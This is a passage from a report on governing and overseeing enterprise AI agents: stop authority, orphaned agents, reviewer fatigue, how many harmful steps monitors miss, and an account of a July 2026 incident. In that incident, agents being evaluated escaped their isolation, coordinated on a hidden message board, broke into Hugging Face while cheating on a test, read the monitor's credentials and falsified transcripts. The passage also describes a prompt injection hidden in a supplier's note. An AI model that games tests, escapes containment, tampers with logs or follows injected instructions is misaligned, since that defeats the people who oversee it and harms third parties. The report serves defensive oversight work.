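| Triage alerts | *Security operations staff* | The unit's governance lead; the council if an event crosses units | *Security operations staff* | *Business and technology teams* |
| Hold stop authority | *Central team* | The unit for its own incidents; the council for company-wide risks | Whoever the decision-rights map names | *Business and technology teams* |
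| Check that monitoring works | *Internal audit* | Central council, through audits | Security team, through rehearsals | Risk control, internal audit and outside firms |

Singapore's framework is closest to the federated structure because product teams monitor agents while security teams set safeguards. A company can also combine structures. For example, a central team could watch for alerts at night, business units could investigate during the day, and internal audit could test both.

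### A payroll alert at 2 a.m.

At 2:00 one morning, the invented company's sales forecasting agent begins reading payroll records. It runs on a service account that can open far more files than a forecast needs. At 40 records a minute, it will have read the records of all 3,000 employees by 3:15. No approval rule applies, because reading a record changes nothing outside the agent's workspace and so is not a consequential action.

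Suppose a detection rule raises an alert at 2:05, after 200 records. From then on, the damage depends mainly on how quickly someone with stop authority acts:

```
records read = 40 × minutes until the agent stops
```

**A central team** responds quickly if it has an analyst on duty. The analyst sees the alert and revokes the agent's access by 2:10, after it has read 400 records. The response is delayed if the analyst doesn't know whether sales has a good reason to use payroll data, such as calculating commissions. If the analyst waits until 2:40 for the head of sales to answer the phone, the agent will have read 1,600 records. A centre of excellence with no operational staff would not learn of the event until morning.

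**A federated structure** could stop the agent before it reads anything. AWS recommends that the central council define boundaries between units' data and enforce them in the company's infrastructure. If the payroll system rejects requests from sales agents, nobody has to intervene. But if the service account has permission to cross that boundary, the alert goes to the sales department's governance lead. If the lead wakes at 2:35, realises that the data belongs to human resources and calls the council, someone with access to the kill switch might stop the agent at 2:50, after it has read 2,000 records.

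**A council with decision rights** can respond only as quickly as its map of those rights allows. If the map makes access to payroll data a trigger for an automatic pause, the agent stops when the rule fires, after 200 records. The security analyst on duty could also stop it within minutes, because the sales agent's map lets them act without consulting anyone. If the council had reserved that decision for the head of sales, and nobody could reach them, the agent would finish at 3:15. The council itself can't intervene in time because it won't meet before morning.

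**Separate lines** leave the response to the team that runs the agent. If an engineer is on call, they might log in and stop it by 2:20, after it has read 800 records. If no one is on call, the agent reads all the records. This structure is most useful the next day, when the second line can ask why a forecasting agent had access to payroll and an auditor can check whether it read the same records on earlier nights without raising an alert.

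These times are invented, but attackers can move as quickly. Kroll's *A New Risk Profile for a New Kind of System* reports that attackers take 29 minutes to spread to other systems after first entering a network, while many CISOs are still confident in a 24-hour response window. In 29 minutes, the sales agent would read 1,160 records.

Most of these fast responses need a person on duty at all hours. A week has 168 hours, so filling one seat around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays or illness. The company's four reviewers couldn't cover it even if they stopped all their daytime reviewing. If five business units each staffed their own seat, they would need at least 21 people. This is a strong practical reason to share overnight triage, even in a federated company.

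Pausing the agent before getting an explanation is usually better than waiting for one. Suppose a late forecast costs $500 and exposing the whole payroll would cost $200,000. A pause that prevents the exposure is worthwhile if the chance that the agent is acting without authority is above 0.25%. One of the security leaders Abe interviewed received an alert about an employee who was about to resign and had sent home a large amount of data. The leader asked about it without blocking anything, and the data turned out to be five years of payslips for tax purposes. With an agent, the company can pause the work first and ask in the morning.

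Englman told Help Net Security that senior leaders decide whether to shut down a critical service during real incidents, because software doesn't understand the business process. The company could let its analyst pause any single agent but require an executive's approval to shut down the payroll system. It also needs to know which agents share an account. If the forecasting agent shares a service account with three others, revoking that account's access will stop all four.

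Deloitte recommends turning a company's appetite for risk into limits that software can enforce, and this event shows why. If the board will accept the exposure of no more than 100 employees' pay records, someone has to stop the agent within two and a half minutes, but the alert takes five minutes. No organisational structure would meet that limit, so the company would have to block access to payroll beforehand or detect the problem faster.

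### The CyberRisk Collaborative's toolkit

A group of security leaders has produced a plan that would fit any of these structures. More than 30 CISOs met weekly in early 2026 through the CyberRisk Collaborative, a members-only community, to discuss how to govern agents, according to Damore (2026), in *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI*. They published the result in July as CyberRisk Alliance's *Agentic AI Executive Reporting Toolkit* (2026), which includes a 90-day plan:

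| Period | Governance | Monitoring and control |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–30 | Write a charter, form a governance team, draft a policy on acceptable use | Make an inventory of current AI use, define risk tiers, choose possible pilots |
| Days 31–60 | Settle the review process, train staff by role | Set controls, logging requirements and access standards; begin pilots |
| Days 61–90 | Approve the first live uses, publish a quarterly plan | Connect monitoring to the security operations centre, launch a dashboard for executives, rehearse an incident |

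The toolkit assigns few duties to named roles. It advises CISOs to treat agents as identities, make sure each has an owner, permissions, logs and accountability, and require stronger approval, monitoring and rollback for agents with more autonomy. The plan assigns monitoring to the security operations centre, the team that handles alerts, in the third month. The governance team has no listed members, and the plan names nobody to triage alerts or stop an agent. CyberRisk Alliance offers templates for a "kill switch framework", an agent inventory and a matrix of human approvals, but only to subscribers.

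The order of the steps creates a risk because pilots begin in the second month, but monitoring doesn't reach security operations until the third. If the sales agent were a pilot on day 45 and read the payroll, the company might log everything it did without anyone watching the log. A company could avoid this by connecting each pilot to security operations before it starts, even if only through a few simple alerts to the analyst on duty.

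The toolkit is more useful for reporting to a board. It lists questions executives should be able to answer, including where the company uses agents, who owns the risks and how the company knows agents are behaving as intended. The 2 a.m. event would also make a good subject for the rehearsal in the third month. Participants could try to name the person who would receive the alert, then call that person's number to see who answers.

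The CISOs' experience gives the plan some credibility, since they have to make such programmes work. But the plan includes no results from companies that have followed it, and CyberRisk Alliance uses it to attract members. An AI agent programme won't be finished after 90 days, because the inventory from the first month goes out of date as soon as someone builds or abandons an agent.

### Agents whose builder has left

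All four structures rely on agents having owners, but owners can leave the company. In Englman's example, an engineer who automated a business process leaves behind five interacting agents that nobody else understands, often with broader access than they need. If the inventory listed a former employee as the owner of the agent in the payroll alert, the analyst could still stop the agent, but nobody could say what it was for or whether it was safe to restart.

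Agents are likely to lose their owners routinely. If 15% of the invented company's employees leave each year, and each of its 200 agents has a single owner, about 30 agents will lose their owner every year. If each agent had two owners and departures were independent, only four or five agents would lose both in the same year.

When employees leave Microsoft, the company deletes their personal agents, as it would their other personal apps. A team agent's lifecycle is tied to attestation, in which people confirm that they are still accountable for it. Deletion prevents forgotten agents from piling up, but it could also break a process that colleagues depend on. If Englman's engineer had owned all five agents personally, deleting them would stop the process on the day the engineer left. Before the engineer leaves, a manager needs to ask what the agents do and move any useful ones to a team.

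Under AWS's structure, the governance council starts periodic reviews, and each agent's named owner retires it if it is little used, has outdated logic or duplicates another agent. If the owner has left, nobody is assigned to make that decision. The council could give it to the unit's governance lead, who would find a new owner or shut the agent down. With reviews alone, held every three months, an agent would go without an owner for about 45 days on average before anyone noticed. KuppingerCole recommends flagging orphaned agents automatically, which would be faster. If the human resources system triggered the flag when someone resigned, the company could reassign the agent before the person's last day.

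A reorganisation can leave many agents without owners at once. According to Public Spectrum, government agencies regularly restructure and transfer responsibilities, and their governance has to survive these changes. In a federated structure, closing a business unit also removes the governance lead who would have noticed that its agents had no owners. Recording the owner as a position, such as head of customer service, helps when one person replaces another but not when the position disappears.

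Surace, commenting on the Five Eyes guidance in Enterprise Security Tech, wants a person to sign off on what each agent can do, which systems it can access and what risks it may take. A new owner who inherits an agent from a former employee can't honestly sign off without reading its instructions and recent traces. CyberRisk Alliance's *The Agentic AI Security Toolkit* lists stale credentials among the risks of software accounts, so the new owner should also replace any passwords or access keys the former employee could have copied.

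If nobody will take responsibility for an agent, the company can suspend it and see who complains. It should keep the agent's settings in the meantime, because if the agent runs only at the end of each quarter, it may be three months before anyone notices that it has stopped.

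## Can people review as fast as agents act?

An approval step holds an agent's action until a person decides, so reviewers can work more slowly than the agent as long as they keep up with the queue. If requests arrive faster than people can judge them, either the work waits or each decision gets less attention. Code review is a good place to see which happens, because software companies have long asked developers to check one another's changes, and their systems record who did.

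### Code review at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set engineers the goal of doubling their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company and their 196,212 pull requests, which GitLab calls merge requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

| Measure | Before | After |
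|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times as many) |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore handled about twice as many pull requests, and the pull requests were longer.

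On these figures, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, as their share of a growing total went from 11% to 32%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Those approvals don't prove neglect, since a reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to say.

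He and colleagues claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality as the amount of code increased. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed flat as a share of pull requests. They also call the merge rate flat, although it fell from 91% to 85% according to a footnote. This is too little evidence to conclude that the missing reviews had not been catching much, because developers only revert a change after noticing a problem, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for months.

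One company's results also can't establish what is typical. This one paid for AI tools without limits and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. Its developers chose when to start using AI, so the effect of the tools is uncertain, and the study's main estimate is 1.46 times rather than 2.09. Late in the period, the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the fall in human review was a management decision and isn't evidence that people had reached their limit.

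Public code gives a broader but less detailed view. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such traces. That gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", whose work shows heavy automation, the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. It later fell below 30%, or to 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout.

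People don't seem to skim the agent-written code they review, so the larger problem is the code that no person looks at. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those from people. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others of the same size and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge.

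### What approval rates can show

Requests to approve single actions are shorter than pull requests and much more frequent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Anthropic thinks many users approve by reflex. It published the figure while explaining why an automated classifier would replace most of the prompts, so it had a reason to prefer that explanation.

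The other explanation is that nearly all the requests are harmless. The approval rate can't settle this, because three things determine how often a reviewer says no:

```
rejection rate = h × d + (1 − h) × f
```

Here h is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the share of harmful requests the reviewer catches, and f is the share of harmless requests the reviewer rejects. A 3% rejection rate could come from a reviewer who makes no mistakes when 3% of requests are harmful. It could also come from a reviewer who misses four out of five harmful requests and rejects 2.8% of harmless ones when 1% of requests are harmful.

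Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they are willing to say no. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a request to list the files in a folder. A developer might reject a plan because it is clumsy.

The 97% also excludes requests that users have turned off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

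Experienced users give the agent more freedom but also interrupt it more often. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, Anthropic's earlier study of autonomy found that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. These users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The Decoder, however, reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but the agent still finished more than 90% of turns without interruption.

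Interruptions are weak evidence of security because developers often step in for other reasons. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, while 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

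The same survey suggests that developers who review an agent's code carefully are little more careful than others about approving its actions. Among developers who said they carefully review most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could be due to chance. Of all the developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents. The sample was not random, and the developers were reporting their own habits, so they may have overstated how careful they are.

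Some of this inattention has done damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

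### Experiments with harmful requests

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. To measure it, researchers have to know which requests are harmful, so they usually plant them. Three recent experiments did this with agents.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had people supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the agent should have done. The 34 people who had to approve each action let through 40.3% of the overreaching ones.

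Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested 80 volunteers on agents' requests that were often harmful only because of what the agent had done earlier. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so an ordinary approval prompt gives the reviewer no reason to refuse. Volunteers who saw ordinary prompts approved 55.0% of harmful requests. Another group, shown the user's original restriction and a short summary of the consequence linked to the steps behind it, approved 24.2%.

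In a much larger experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (14%) refused it. The classifier that Anthropic was promoting blocked 89% of the same commands.

| Experiment | Harmful requests each person saw | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
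| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence summary | 6 of 12 | 76% |
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 14% |

People did worst where harmful requests were rarest, as you would expect if they stop looking for something they rarely find. The tasks and participants also differed, so rarity may not be the whole explanation. But far fewer than half the requests a reviewer sees at a real company will be harmful, so the first two experiments probably overstate how vigilant people would be at work.

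Anthropic's result may instead understate how often people catch dangerous commands, because the testers weren't protecting their own code and had nothing to lose by clicking "approve". But they also knew they were being evaluated, which normally makes people more careful. The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That looks like fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers, unless the dangerous command appeared at a random point. Anthropic doesn't say whether it did.

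Intending to review AI-written code carefully doesn't seem to ensure that people do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall. The researchers found a gap between how reviewers said they would work and what they did.

### What a reviewer needs

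Carelessness does not explain all of these failures. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychology, law and computer science to set out the conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the skill, authority and willingness to intervene, and intervention must be possible. The organisation must also give them enough time.

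**Information** has the best experimental support of these conditions. At the invented company, a refund reviewer can't spot a double payment if the request shows only the order number and the amount. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% to 43.3% when people saw exactly what the tool would do, and to 32.5% when they also saw the original restriction and a full log.

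The invented company would run short of reviewer time first. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with the consequence summary. If every action needed approval, the company's four reviewers would have 14 seconds per request. That is almost enough for the ordinary prompt, but reviewers using it approved more than half of the harmful requests. With the consequence summary, the company would need at least ten reviewers, and they might still miss a quarter of the harmful requests.

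**Competence** means more than knowing that agents can be dangerous. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. Warnings alone are therefore unlikely to help much. Gaube and colleagues add that people may lose the expertise they need to review an agent's work if the agent does all the work they used to practise on.

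**Authority** must include a working way to stop the agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists agents that carry on after a user tries to interrupt them as one of the ways people lose control. A reviewer may also have the right to refuse but good reasons not to use it. The company described by He and colleagues measured its success in merged pull requests, so a reviewer who delayed one was working against the target.

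Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped them find unclear responsibilities, but they did not measure whether it prevented harm. Even so, they warn persuasively that a company only appears to have control if it gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. The reviewer may then take the blame for what the company failed to provide.

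### Fewer and better-chosen approvals

The most common proposal is to ask people less often. Sorting actions by risk would shorten the queue, and fewer requests should mean less fatigue. But Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. If real reviewers perform similarly, fewer requests won't be enough.

Improving the requests looks more promising, but it may also lead reviewers to refuse more harmless actions. As Hossain and colleagues added information, approval of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. The same drop across 8,000 mostly harmless actions a day would mean about 470 more wrong refusals. It is also unclear how much the summary adds to a full log. The two differed by about eight percentage points, but the estimate is compatible with no difference. When the harm depended on a chain of several files, people did equally badly with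 both.

It also matters who decides which actions need approval. Yan let some participants write their own rules in advance about which actions could run and which needed a prompt. Among the first 94 participants, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action. People who had written rules also approved 66.8% of the overreaching requests that still reached them. They may have trusted that the rules had dealt with anything serious, but Yan cautions that the rules affected which requests they saw, so the comparison doesn't establish a cause. A security team might write better rules than individual users, but Yan didn't test that.

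Software should not create permission rules from people's past approvals. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners, surveyed another 115, and concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A tool that turned ten approvals into a standing permission would keep allowing actions that someone may have approved only because they were tired.

Companies could also ask people to approve plans instead of single actions, since people evidently read plans. One decision could then cover dozens of steps. But approving a plan protects a company only if something checks that the agent keeps to it. In the invoice scenario, the plan to send summary totals was fine when the user approved it, and the agent departed from it only after reading the supplier's note.

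### Reviewing a sample

A company can also let most actions proceed and have people examine a random sample afterwards. The invented company's four reviewers could make 560 careful decisions a day, which would cover 7% of its actions. Because nobody is waiting for an answer, the reviewers can take the time to read the whole trace.

Sampling works well for common errors. If 1% of the 8,000 daily actions were wrong, five or six of the 80 errors would fall into the sample. Reviewers who caught only half of those would still learn on the first day that something was wrong. But a single harmful action has a 93% chance of escaping the sample, and even if a reviewer finds it, the money is already gone or the table is already empty. Sampling can measure how well agents are doing and find repeated faults, but it can't replace approval for rare, destructive actions.

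He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may skip human review and keeping track of the code that people no longer review. A company could take its sample from that code. People would then check at least some of the 32% that had no human review, which would give the company some evidence about whether it was right to stop reviewing that code.

### Planting test cases

None of these remedies measures how good a company's reviewers are. To find out, the company needs to plant harmful requests in the ordinary queue, as suggested earlier. The software in front of the tool must reject a planted request even if a reviewer approves it. Reviewers should know that the company runs such tests, but not when.

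*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found only moderate agreement (kappa 0.52) when reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not. If reviewers can't agree that a request is harmful, approving it isn't clearly a mistake. The company could score only the cases that several experts agree on, though these will tend to be the obvious ones. It should include some cases that depend on earlier steps, like the invoice file, and report the results for those separately.

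Suppose the company sorts its actions so that 2,400 a day need approval, and plants one harmful request in every 200. That makes 12 a day, or three per reviewer, and about 100 in eight or nine working days. If reviewers caught 50 of the 100, their true catch rate would probably lie between 40% and 60%. Planting makes harmful requests more common, which may keep reviewers more alert, so a one-off test could overstate their usual catch rate. If the company kept planting requests permanently, the extra alertness would be a benefit and the measured rate would be the real one.

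The result would replace the most doubtful number in the earlier calculation of when approval saves more than it costs, which assumed that a two-minute review catches 80% of wrong refunds. At that rate, reviewing a $180 refund saves $1.44 and costs $1. If a two-minute review caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it would save 24 cents and still cost $1. A 14-second review costs about 12 cents, so it would save slightly more than it costs even at 13.6%, but the company would still pay out 86% of the wrong refunds.

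Measuring the share of planted harmful actions that reviewers catch at realistic volume would settle the dispute. Anthropic's experiment comes closest, but its testers saw only one planted command each and had nothing of their own at stake. A company could do better by randomly assigning its reviewers to 140, 600 or 2,000 requests a day for a few weeks, with the same kinds of harmful request hidden in each queue. It would also count how often they refused legitimate requests. The largest queue at which reviewers still caught as large a share of the harmful requests as the company needs would be the number of actions they can review in a day.

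## How much do automated monitors miss?

If people can judge only a few hundred actions a day, software has to choose which ones they see. A harmful action can get past that software in three ways. The agent may be outside the monitoring, the monitor may check the action without flagging it, or it may raise an alert that nobody acts on in time. These losses multiply:

```
share stopped = share monitored × share flagged × share acted on in time
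```

Suppose the invented company monitors 160 of its 200 agents, its monitor flags 95% of those agents' harmful actions, and staff act in time on half of the alerts. If every agent is equally likely to do harm, the company stops 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.50 = 38% of harmful actions, even though the monitor's vendor could truthfully advertise a 95% detection rate.

### Agents outside the monitoring

In Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Benchmark 2026*, 67% of the 300 US security leaders surveyed reported limited visibility into where and how their companies were using AI. Pentera sells software that tests companies' defences, and it commissioned the survey from the research firm Global Surveyz, which collected the answers in December 2025. The respondents came from a business research panel and held executive or vice-president roles at companies with at least 3,000 employees.

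The 67% combines the 66% of respondents who said their visibility was limited and the 1% who said they had none. The other 33% said their visibility was good but that their companies probably had some unauthorised AI, so nobody claimed full visibility. Visibility seems to be better at larger companies, since 57% of respondents at companies with 10,000 or more employees reported limited visibility, compared with 78% at the smallest companies.

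The survey doesn't show how many companies have lost track of their agents, because it asked about AI systems in general. An employee using an unapproved chatbot would count, and so would an unregistered agent that can issue refunds. Pentera's press release also overstates the results. Its headline is *AI is Spreading Faster Than Companies Can Secure it, CISO Survey Finds* (2026), but 55% of respondents said their AI systems had the same level of security controls as the rest of their IT, and 44% said AI security was behind.

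In *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, reports a survey of more than 300 CISOs and security executives. Fewer than half could confidently say where their AI agents were, what the agents could access or what they had permission to do.

Both vendors benefit from these findings, and both surveys measure what executives believe. A confident CISO may be wrong about how many agents the company has. An auditor would get better evidence by comparing traces with the model provider's bill.

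The missing agents may also be riskier than the others, because someone who hasn't registered an agent may not have limited its permissions either. If the invented company's 40 unmonitored agents were each three times as likely to do harm as the rest, they would cause 43% of the harmful actions while making up 20% of the agents.

### One harmful step in 10,000

Even if the company monitored every agent, harmful steps would be hard to find because they are rare. Suppose that 100 of its 1,000,000 daily steps are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

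```
real alerts  =     100 × 0.95 =     95
false alerts = 999,900 × 0.01 =  9,999
total                         = 10,094
```

Only about one alert in 106 is real. The company's four reviewers can together check 560 alerts a day carefully, so if they chose alerts at random, they would reach about five of the 95 real ones. The monitor misses five harmful steps, and the reviewers would not reach another 90.

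A monitor that caught 99% would add only four real alerts to the 10,000. Reducing false alarms would help far more. To bring the total down to 560 alerts, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one harmless step in 2,150, instead of one in 100.

Engineers can usually reduce false alarms by making a monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more harmful steps. Suppose a less sensitive version caught only 60% of harmful steps and wrongly flagged 0.04% of harmless ones. It would raise 460 alerts, 60 of them real, and the reviewers could read them all. They would see 60 harmful steps a day instead of five, even though the monitor's catch rate had fallen by more than a third. A company comparing products therefore needs to know each product's catch rate and false-alarm rate, and how many alerts its own staff can read.

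### Grouping alerts and limiting permissions

The company can also group alerts by task, because a trace already links each step to its task. Suppose the million steps make up 50,000 tasks of 20 steps each, and the 100 harmful steps fall in 25 tasks, four in each. The company uses the original monitor but alerts people only when it flags at least three steps in the same task. Three false flags rarely occur in the same task, so this rule produces only about 50 false alerts a day. It still catches nearly all of the 25 harmful tasks, so reviewers receive about 75 alerts a day, of which one in three is real.

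Real results would probably be worse. The calculation assumes that false flags are independent, but a monitor that wrongly flags one step of an unusual month-end task will probably wrongly flag others too. A task with a single harmful step, such as a deletion, would almost never reach three flags, so the company would need a separate rule that alerts people to severe actions at the first flag.

Tighter permissions leave the monitor with fewer steps to check and fewer harmful ones to catch. Suppose they made 60 of the 100 harmful steps impossible and left only 50,000 steps a day that could do serious damage. If the monitor checked only those, it would raise 538 alerts, of which 38 would be real.

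| Arrangement | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Real alerts the reviewers reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert on every flagged step | 10,094 | 95 | About 5 |
| Less sensitive monitor | 460 | 60 | 60 |
| Alert on three flags in one task | About 75 | About 25 tasks | About 25 tasks |
| Tighter permissions | 538 | 38, with 60 other steps blocked | 38 |

Tighter permissions work best in this example because they prevent most of the harm. A company that monitors only some steps has to be right about which ones are safe to ignore. A monitor that checked only consequential actions would have missed the sales forecasting agent reading the payroll at 2 a.m.

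### Alerts that analysts can't explain

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise real alerts. Englman, a CISO, told Help Net Security that this assumption often fails in teams that rely too much on automated tools. "You get an alert, but your analyst doesn't understand the alert," he said. "And you have two million alerts, and then what?" One analyst making 140 careful decisions a day would need about 57 years to review two million alerts.

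Englman's complaint was about automated security operations in general, but it also applies to agents. A rule that compares an agent with its own past can flag agent 117 as behaving unusually without giving a reason, and by default the trace omits the text that might explain it. An analyst could do much more with an alert that read "Agent 117 refunded an order it had already refunded at 10:14" and linked to both traces.

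Englman judges analysts by whether they can explain what an alert means and what triggered it. Without that understanding, he says, an analyst's fifty-fifty guess is no better than a model's. An analyst guessing this way would dismiss half of the real alerts, however good the monitor was.

Hiring more analysts won't fix this if none of them has the experience. Englman says entry-level applicants are plentiful, but people with at least five years of operational work are scarce, and automation threatens the junior jobs where applicants would gain that experience. Pentera's respondents also seem to lack expertise more than money. Asked for their two biggest barriers to securing AI, 50% chose a lack of internal expertise and 17% chose a limited budget. Their companies used an average of 47 security products, so an analyst may have to check several of them to understand one event.

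Englman finds AI useful for searching logs, where it can do hours of an analyst's work much faster, but he objects to the claim that it can run security operations without people.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether models can exploit security flaws. It had turned off some of the safeguards it uses for customers and relied on isolated environments to contain the agents. The agents escaped, communicated through an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on the test.

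Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

OpenAI had two kinds of monitoring that could have helped. A cybersecurity tool monitored its research systems for suspicious activity, and chain-of-thought monitoring used software to read the reasoning a model writes as it works. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), chain-of-thought monitoring covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations.

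The technical report by OpenAI and the disclosure by Hugging Face give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What people or monitors noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board |
| 27 June | The security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
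| 5 July | Another alert led responders to a shared service that agents had taken over | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's timeline lists no alert | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | It removed the attackers and published an account |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |
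| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | It contacted Hugging Face and connected the two incidents |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the attack. Responders understood it well enough to identify the evaluation and the message board, but they let the run continue. A more accurate monitor would not have changed that decision. OpenAI needed a rule for when agents leave their assigned area, and someone with the authority and the duty to apply it.

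Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack, which involved evaluation runs that OpenAI launched later. But it could have led OpenAI to investigate the agents' behaviour before starting again. After the alert on 5 July, responders repaired the service and removed the credentials the agents had used. They would have learned from the late May information that agents were also communicating when they were supposed to be isolated, but it had not reached the people in charge.

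Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely agrees. Its technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and its public summary says they should have triggered one.

During the delay on 19 July, after the alert but before responders began stopping the runs, agents read 956 secrets from an OpenAI store, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. A company should keep its monitor's credentials out of reach of the agents it monitors. Otherwise, an agent that gains access to other systems may also be able to interfere with the monitor.

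### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face detected the attack with its own automated monitoring. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI model sorted the company's security telemetry, and the connection between several signals revealed the intrusion. This is a real example of detecting an attack by grouping alerts, although the company does not report how many false alarms its system raises.

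By then the agents had moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, taking credentials and copying private code. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that this did not always happen before.

Hugging Face used AI again to investigate more than 17,000 recorded events, which it says took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. This also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Other companies could avoid this delay by choosing and testing a suitable model in advance.

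### How far the evidence goes

Wijk and colleagues give independent evidence about what the agents did, but not about how OpenAI responded. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Their work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes, so the account of OpenAI's alerts and decisions comes from OpenAI. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI check its key findings.

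The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, and they say that, apart from what the report notes, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The three investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents".

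Agents may also tamper with the records that monitors depend on. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Both could be true if the monitors use separate records. The Five Eyes agencies advise keeping agents from altering logs, which would reduce this risk.

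An office agent is much less likely to behave this way. OpenAI tested a model's tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. A company therefore can't use the incident to estimate how often its refund agent will go wrong. The failures in OpenAI's response are more relevant, because any company can restart a system before understanding what happened or fail to pass on a warning beyond one team.

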